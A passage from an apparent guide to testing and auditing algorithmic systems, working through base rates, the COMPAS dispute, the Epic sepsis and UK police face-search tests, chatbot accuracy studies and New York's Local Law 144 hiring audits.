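The software flags 590 people, of whom 495 (84%) are honest. It wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants, and there are so many honest claimants that this 5% far outnumbers all the fraudsters.

The base rate is the share of cases that really are positive, here 1%. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would be wrong about only 17% of the people it flagged, and in a test set that was half fraud, it would be wrong about 5%. An outside body should therefore ask what share of the vendor's test cases were fraudulent before it relies on the vendor's precision figure. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right in 99% of cases, compared with 95% for this software.

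Whether 84% is acceptable depends on what happens next. If a clerk checks a payslip and closes the case, the office may reasonably accept many false alarms. False alarms are less acceptable if the software stops payments or issues penalties by itself, as Michigan's did. For even half the accusations to be right, the specificity would have to exceed 99%.

The table also shows why error rates for small groups are unreliable. Suppose ten of the 100 fraudulent claims came from a minority group and the software missed two. Its measured false negative rate for the group is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Ferrara calls this a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to detect unfairness.

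### Why equal precision forces unequal false positive rates

Differences in base rates also make measures of fairness conflict. For example, a tool might predict who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 defendants, with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both. The groups differ only in their base rates: 50% of the first group reoffend and 30% of the second.

| | First group | Second group |
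|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (65%) | 325 | 195 |
| Everyone it flags, if 60% of flags are right | 542 | 325 |
| People it flags wrongly | 217 | 130 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one in the first group as in the second.

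The general formula follows from the same steps. If p is the base rate, the tool correctly flags p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with the same precision and false negative rate for both groups must have a different false positive rate for each. The exceptions are a tool whose flags are always right and one that never flags a reoffender.

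### What ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS disagreed about

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe and used by US courts. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

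Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly. Chouldechova found recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants in the same data. With those base rates, a score that was equally precise for both groups could not also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. ProPublica asked how the score treated people who would not reoffend, while Northpointe asked how far a judge could trust a high score.

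The formula explains only part of the gap. With precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for everyone, these base rates would give false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. The actual White rate was lower because COMPAS also missed a larger share of White reoffenders. Differences in age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge did not fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for those factors.

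A developer can choose which measure to equalise, but each choice has a drawback. To give Black defendants the same false positive rate as White defendants while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. A defendant's race would then affect how a court read the score, which many people would also call unfair.

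Calculation can't settle whether wrongly detaining someone is worse than wrongly releasing someone, or whether courts should use such scores at all. It also can't show how much of the difference in base rates reflects behaviour and how much reflects policing. An outside body can at least publish the base rate, precision and both error rates for each group, so that readers can see which of these measures a claim of fairness omits.

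### A health-risk score that predicted cost

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute accepted the same record of who had reoffended. But in a 2019 study of a US health-risk score, whether the system looked biased depended on the choice of ground truth. Hospitals used the score to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

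The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, and it was fair by that standard, since Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. But at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that accurately predicted spending underestimated how ill Black patients were.

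The researchers calculated that if equally ill patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A count of diagnoses is also an imperfect measure of health, because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. But the researchers also found that Black patients had worse results on measurements such as blood pressure, which makes the conclusion much stronger.

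The researchers told the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Together they tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The developer would have missed the bias if it had tested the original only against the outcome it was built to predict.

### The external test of Epic's sepsis model

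Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although there was little independent evidence about its accuracy.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test covering 38,455 stays at their hospital. To identify which patients had sepsis, they used national surveillance criteria and also diagnosis codes combined with clinical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

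At the alert level tested, the model gave a warning in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, but staff would have had to review nearly 7,000 flagged stays to find them.

Such studies often also report the area under the curve, the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it. Moving the alert level would have changed the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but not the area under the curve, which is calculated across every possible level.

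In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

A second Michigan study, from 2024, looked at when the original model issued its warnings. Over the whole hospital stay, the area under the curve was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly 0.5 when they used only scores from before doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions. The model had probably been relying on signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. An evaluator therefore needs to know when each piece of information entered the record, because a warning doesn't help the patient if the doctor already suspects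 sepsis.

Both studies took place at one institution, and other hospitals may have had better results. Hospitals are well placed to check because they have both the warnings and the eventual diagnoses.

### The laboratory test of Britain's police face search

A laboratory testing face recognition can avoid many disputes about ground truth by recruiting people whose identity it knows. British police search a national database for faces taken from CCTV, phones and social media. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The government commissioned a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025.

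The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It added these to a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was false.

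When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three searches. The number of false matches depended heavily on the threshold, the minimum similarity score at which the software lists a photograph as a possible match.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, all searches | False matches, Black women | False matches, White women |
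|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for White women. That ratio is very imprecise, because the figure for White women probably rests on a single false match in about 800 searches, but the gap itself is not in doubt. The rate for Black men at this threshold was only 0.4%, so a test that reported results by race but not by sex would have missed that the problem was mostly in searches for Black women.

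The person at risk is the one in the database whom the software wrongly suggests, usually someone of the same race and sex as the person in the searched image. The laboratory estimated the race and sex of the people who would be wrongly suggested if the searches had the same demographic mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top matches, and Asian men accounted for 7% of the arrests but 27% of the false top matches.

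The share of matches that are false also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people searched for who are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80. If half of the women are in the database, the software will find about 497 of them and produce about 50 false matches. If only a tenth are in it, the software will find about 99 and produce about 89 false matches. Nobody knows which of these base rates is closer to the one in real police searches.

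The laboratory used clear photographs, while police often have a blurred image from a shop camera. It also used a database about a hundredth of the size of the real one and deliberately balanced the groups in it. Its error rates are therefore good evidence of bias in the software, but a poor estimate of how many mistakes police see. Officers are also supposed to check each possible match, and the test did not cover that step.

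### Which threshold the police chose

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the facial recognition bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

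On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most false matches and lost fewer than two correct matches in every 100 searches. Police lost three-quarters of their possible matches at the stricter setting. This may be partly because poor images get low scores even when the match is right, in which case the change did lose real suspects. But many of the lost matches may have been wrong. Forces would have to record the outcome of each lead to find out.

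The Home Office and the police would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and those are the thresholds with large gaps between groups.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police chiefs had known for over a year. By then, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design".

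A later inspection gives another reason not to rely on that record. The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software still had problems with bias. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. It adds that police did not always log their use of the system. Without complete logs linked to the outcome of each case, neither the police nor an inspector can calculate the precision.

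The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. The laboratory found no significant differences between groups in that software and a 100% success rate in finding the right person, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Police could also have been using a newer version of the old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that their version dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated the software several times since. The results therefore can't be applied to Cognitec's current product.

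The error rate of live face recognition, which scans passers-by, is disputed because errors can be divided by either the number of faces scanned or the number of alerts. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, Bot Mutiny reports. That is one error for about every 153,000 faces. But if each arrest came from one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7%. The first figure is more relevant to someone walking past the camera, and the second to an officer deciding whether to stop someone the system has flagged. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

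### Grading chatbots' answers to news questions

A chatbot's answer can be accurate in one sentence and misleading in the next, so testers usually need people to grade it. The largest outside test of this kind in 2025 was *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October. In it, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked the free versions a shared set of 30 news questions, to which some broadcasters added their own, and collected about 3,000 answers.

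Journalists at the participating broadcasters graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

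The 20% is therefore the relevant figure for a reader who cares only about facts, since the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. The number of answers also makes the study seem more precise than it is. Asking 30 questions in many languages shows only how the assistants handle those 30 stories, and a different month's news might have been easier or harder.

Journalists are well qualified to spot an error in a story they have covered. But these journalists may have marked sourcing strictly, because their employers compete with chatbots for readers and want chatbots to credit news sources properly. Graders in one newsroom may also have been harsher than those in another. Anyone repeating the study could reduce both problems by hiding the assistant's name and having a second newsroom regrade a sample.

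A smaller BBC test of the same four assistants a few months earlier found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the later study. The questions had changed, so the drop is only rough evidence of improvement. The answers in the larger study date from May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced them.

### Testing voting advice against a known answer

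Shortly before the October 2025 parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots on voting advice without using human graders. It built profiles of imaginary voters from the positions that parties take in two established Dutch voting guides, so it knew in advance which party matched each profile.

In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

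The ground truth is only as good as the voting guides, which simplify each party's programme and cover only selected issues. A chatbot could reasonably give more weight to immigration than to farming, for example, but that hardly justifies recommending one party to a voter who holds exactly the positions of another. The test also used complete, tidy profiles, whereas real voters may ask vaguer questions and get worse advice.

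### Consumer tests with planted mistakes

Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions on subjects such as money, law, health and travel to six AI tools in 2025. Its specialists scored the answers for accuracy, usefulness and other qualities. Perplexity scored highest at 71%, ChatGPT scored 64%, and Meta AI scored lowest at 55%.

These are quality scores, so Perplexity's 71% doesn't mean that it got 29% of its facts wrong. The ranking near the top is also uncertain. If each answer had been marked pass or fail, a score of 71% on 40 questions would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Comparisons between tools are somewhat more reliable because every tool answered the same questions.

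One of the questions deliberately misstated the annual limit on ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. It asked how to invest an allowance of £25,000, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. A planted mistake gives graders a clear fact to check, which leaves little room for disagreement. It also tests whether a chatbot will correct a user, which questions without mistakes can't do.

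## Commissioning an audit and judging whether to trust it

Most people who rely on an audit have done no testing of their own and have to decide how far to believe a report, often one that the vendor or deployer paid for. It helps to consider, in order, what the auditor examined, what counted as a fault, who did the work, what evidence they used, what they published and what happened afterwards.

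The largest public collection of such reports on hiring software comes from New York City. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests a hiring tool's disparate impact, at least by race and sex. Since July 2023 the city has been able to penalise employers that use such a tool without an audit from the past year and a published summary of the results. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

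### Scope

Whoever commissions an audit has to name the product, the version, the task and the decision it supports. The most common mistake is to examine one use of a product and then make claims about all its uses. Readers have reason to suspect this when a report names the product but not the task.

In June 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and in 62% of the audits they could not tell which job the tool screened for.

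One dispute over an audit's scope involved HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews. In January 2021 the company announced that an audit by data scientist Cathy O'Neil's firm had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the audit, objected that it covered only one use and had not examined the facial analysis that had drawn much of the criticism. There was a case for leaving out facial analysis, since HireVue was dropping it, but a job applicant who read the announcement would have thought the audit covered much more than it did.

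Under Local Law 144, employers first judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weights more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. If the score and the interview each get 40% and references get 20%, the law doesn't apply, even though the software has just as much influence.

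Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, while an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This gap doesn't measure how many companies are breaking the law, because some of that software doesn't score anyone, some of the companies may not hire in New York, and the researchers probably missed some audits. Outsiders can't distinguish employers the law doesn't cover from those ignoring it, since neither group publishes an audit.

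### Criteria

Before anyone sees the results, the auditor and the client should agree in writing on what to measure and what result would count as a failure. Otherwise they can choose a flattering measure afterwards.

Local Law 144 specifies what an audit must measure but sets no passing score. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" if the results look bad. One sample audit in the city's rule covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The audit reports an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 people, and fully complies with the law. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employer, but a different agency, the city's Commission on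 Human Rights, enforces it.

For tools that give a score, the city's measure can miss a gap in who the employer selects. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. A report that gives "scoring rates" without results at the employer's own cut-off has this weakness.

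A ratio above 1 is also a warning sign. The rule compares each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one that did in 54% of the audits. The auditors had often disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison, for example when the top group was very small. A reader can recalculate the ratios if the report gives the number of people in each group.

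### Independence

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to please the client. The contract can weaken that incentive by setting a fee that doesn't depend on the result, letting the auditor choose the sample, and limiting the client's changes to factual corrections. It should also state who can publish the full report.

New York's rule disqualifies an auditor who helped to build, distribute or use the tool. It also bars an auditor from working for the vendor or the employer, or having a financial stake in either, "at any point during the bias audit". This restriction includes no waiting period before or after the audit. The city doesn't approve auditors. Three firms produced 56% of the reports in the study.

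The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter with the auditors of very large online platforms. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after it. The auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the outcome. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

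The main sign of poor independence in a finished report is that it doesn't disclose who paid for the audit and on what terms. A weaker sign is that the auditor has no record of failing a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, but no published audit in which a tool had failed any of them. That auditor's clients may have had tools that met the standards, or clients with bad results may have kept them private.

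### The pymetrics audit of seven models

An audit paid for by a vendor can be honest and accurate and still fail to answer the main question. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes an audit that pymetrics funded at Northeastern University. The company claimed that it tested each candidate model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it where necessary before any employer used it. The auditors found that the seven models they inspected had been built this way.

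*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) was co-written with staff of the audited company, including its co-founder Frida Polli. Readers should know about the company's involvement, but it doesn't make the finding wrong. On their web page, *Algorithm Audits*, the team describes the work as a collaborative audit and distinguishes it from audits done without a company's knowledge.

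Later records from real use showed adverse impact against Black applicants for about one position in ten. Both results can be right because they concern different people. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the Black people and 50% of the White people in the vendor's test data, a ratio of 1.0. If 45% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White applicants for a particular job then play the games in a way that earns a recommendation, the ratio for that job is 0.75, even though nobody has changed the model or lied about it.

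Seven models were also too few to represent the rest. If one position in ten has a problem, a random sample of seven will include no problem positions almost half the time. The audit was good evidence that the company's procedure existed and worked as described. An employer that wanted to know about its own applicants needed records of real decisions, like those Bommasani and colleagues used.

### Evidence

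The best evidence is usually a full set of recent decisions from the deployer relying on the audit, but auditors often have other data instead. In the New York study, 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the other 9%.

The law permits test data when an audit has too few real cases for statistical significance, and the city sets no standard for how to create that data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result whatever the tool does, so the audit provided no evidence about the tool.

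The city forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, for example from names, so an employer that never asks about them has little historical data that an auditor can use. The city's guidance lets such an employer use test data instead. This gives employers an incentive to record less about their applicants, because the audit can then find less.

Even real data may come from other employers. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The city doesn't require the pooled jobs to be similar, so a bank's audit could be based almost entirely on data about warehouse applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading.

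They also found identical figures in reports by different employers. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to share results from the same analyses. Pooled data could explain this without any wrongdoing, but applicants could not learn from such figures how the company they applied to had treated them.

Figures pooled across jobs can pass even when the figures for individual jobs fail, as happened at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance doesn't address this, and they recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

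Missing information about applicants' race or sex affected 83% of the audits. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out, so readers can at least check how much the missing data could change the results. In the city's sample audit of a CV screener, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, and the calculation leaves out 250 people. Black applicants make up 15% of those whose race is known. If they also make up 15% of the 250, about 38 Black applicants were left out, and the ratio would fall to 0.77 if the tool rejected all of them.

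Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone missing belonged to the group in question, and 28% if the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest. Both figures are worst cases, because the researchers also assumed that the tool rejected all the missing people.

According to the published figures, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Chance would produce some of these low ratios, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for groups of only a dozen people.

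### Is the tested version the one in use?

Vendors update software often, so an audit of last year's model may describe a tool nobody uses any more. The New York audits gave no version numbers, so Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a tool had changed substantially between 2023 and 2024. When a group's results changed, they couldn't say whether the difference came from the software or the applicants.

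An auditor can check the match in three steps.

1. Record what was tested. This means the version number, the date, the cut-off score and the list of inputs, and for a product built on a language model, the name of that model and the instructions it receives. The auditor should also compute a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.

2. Send a fixed set of cases through the live product, using the deployer's ordinary account, and compare the scores with those from the audit. If the live version would treat 5% of such cases differently, 60 cases have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference.

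3. Take real cases from the deployer's decision log and run them through the audited version. If the scores don't match, the vendor may have given the auditor a special copy, or changed the product since.

The hash is convincing only if the auditor can compute it on the deployer's copy. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the auditor has to trust the vendor's word about the hash, so the second and third steps matter more. Language models can give the same CV different scores on different tries. When they do, the auditor has to repeat each case and compare the averages.

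New York's rule requires a new audit when a year has passed. It has no separate trigger for a change in the tool, so a vendor that retrained its model the day after an audit could leave employers relying on the old result for months. One could argue that a retrained model is a new tool and needs its own audit, but the rule doesn't say how much change that would take. A contract can be more precise:

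| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A repair or redesign that shouldn't affect scores | The fixed set of cases; nothing more if the scores match |
| The cut-off score | Selection and error rates, recalculated from existing scores |
| The training data, the inputs or the underlying model | The whole audit |
| The job, the country or the kind of applicant | The measurements, on the new applicants |
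| A recommendation becomes an automatic decision | The choice of criteria first, then the error rates |

The second row is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. British police drastically changed their face search results by adjusting one threshold.

### The report

A useful audit report contains enough detail for someone else to check the calculations and challenge them. Local Law 144 requires much of this detail. An employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the date it began using the tool. It may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but it must explain why and still publish that group's numbers.

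Many reports fell short of this minimum. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of the audits. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. Checking one row takes a minute, and an error is a good reason to doubt the rest.

The reports were hard to find because the city has no central collection. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' websites. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the older audit, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. The researchers recommend a public register and a rule that employers keep old audits online. Until then, anyone who finds an audit should save a copy immediately.

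An audit's summary may also claim more than its tables support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another report used only test data and marked every result green.

### Follow-up, and the Comptroller's review

An audit that finds a fault achieves little unless somebody has to fix it and somebody else checks the fix. The client can agree in advance who will respond, by what date, and who will retest. A report with recommendations but no names or dates suggests that nobody agreed on these. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found a subsequent 2024 audit for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools.

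New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for checking up on employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's performance of this duty from July 2023 to June 2025. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) identifies the review as Audit Report 2024-N-6 and reports its conclusion that the department had no effective system of enforcement.

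The department relied on complaints, and the Comptroller counted two in two years. State auditors tested the city's 311 helpline by calling with complaints about a hiring tool, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. (Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the 2025 study.) The city also asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which few applicants could know.

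The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. None of these violations had yet been proved, and one company could account for several. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but according to the Comptroller it hadn't properly used either.

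The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including ones for better complaint handling and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state had found. This makes its claim about non-compliance hard to accept, because the department would have little evidence of violations if it didn't look for them.

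A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), from April, describes cases about delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' fees, among other things, but none under Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. By November his department had more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, through New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

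### Do weak audits do more harm than good?

Critics call the worst outcome "audit washing", in which an untested or biased product gets a certificate, buyers and applicants stop asking questions, and the product ends up with more credibility than if it had never been audited. New York offers some support for this, since news reports in 2023 said its law made companies prove that their software wasn't racist or sexist, which it has never required. An auditor can also try several datasets or models and present the most flattering one, and a reader who sees only the final table can't tell that this happened.

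One argument for audits is that even a poor one leaves a record. The city and the state took the 32 companies they reviewed from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. Without the law, those lists, the finding of 17 potential violations and the study of 116 audits would not exist. The law also revealed the missing data by requiring auditors to count it.

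The reply is convincing about the tables but much less so about the verdicts. Critics can work with a table of group sizes, rates and the number of unknown applicants even if the auditor drew the wrong conclusion from it, but they can't check a bare statement that a tool "passed". A legislature worried about audit washing could therefore require the numbers and restrict such claims. Gerchick and colleagues would instead let auditors reach a verdict under clear published guidelines, so that ordinary readers can understand the result. That would require a pass mark, which New York avoided setting.

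Other states rely less on audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees about their use of AI, but it does not require an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices, but a court may consider an employer's bias testing when it judges a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, but it could also reward a weak test with a good result unless the court looks closely at how the test was done.

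### Platform audits and a draft standard in Europe

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks it creates for people's rights, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report and its own response, though it can remove confidential information. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024.

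The EU's approach is nearly the reverse of New York's. It requires a verdict and a response but does not prescribe a calculation. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against a risk, and the auditor starts from benchmarks the platform supplies. An auditor could therefore give Facebook a positive opinion on its handling of discrimination because it had a sensible process, even if its job advertisements still went mostly to one sex. A reader who wants to know who sees the advertisements would need to check whether the report includes a test of that.

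Under the EU's AI Act, vendors of hiring and credit systems mostly assess their own products against the Act's requirements. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the system, which New York's rule doesn't require. European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18283, on how to measure and manage bias. Standards are voluntary, but if the European Commission formally references this one, vendors that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

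A standard could settle much of what auditors in New York had to improvise, such as how to treat missing data or build a test set. It is less likely to set a maximum acceptable gap, which depends on the use and on national discrimination law. Napolitano complains that AI companies still decide what "fair" means under the Act, and a standard that prescribes a procedure but no limit would not address that complaint.

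### Ten questions to ask of an audit report

An audit that leaves the first and fifth questions unanswered provides almost no evidence about the product in use, even if the rest of it is careful.

1. Which version did the auditor test, and how did anyone confirm that it is the one in use? A version number alone shows only what the vendor called it.
2. Which job, which decision and which applicants does the audit cover? Compare this with the claim on the vendor's website.
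3. Who chose the auditor, who paid, and could the client change or block the report?
4. What result would have counted as a failure, and who decided that before the work began?
5. Did the data come from real cases, and how many came from the deployer relying on the audit? If the auditor used test data, look for an explanation of how they made it.
6. How many people did the auditor leave out because their race or sex was unknown? Recalculate the lowest ratio as if the tool had rejected those who probably belonged to that group.
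7. Does the measure use the deployer's real cut-off, or a convenient one such as the median?
8. Are there separate results for each job and for combined groups such as Black women, with the number of people in each?
9. Did the auditor check whether the decisions were correct, or only whether groups got equal results? Most bias audits do only the second.
10. What did the company change because of the audit, and who tested it again afterwards?
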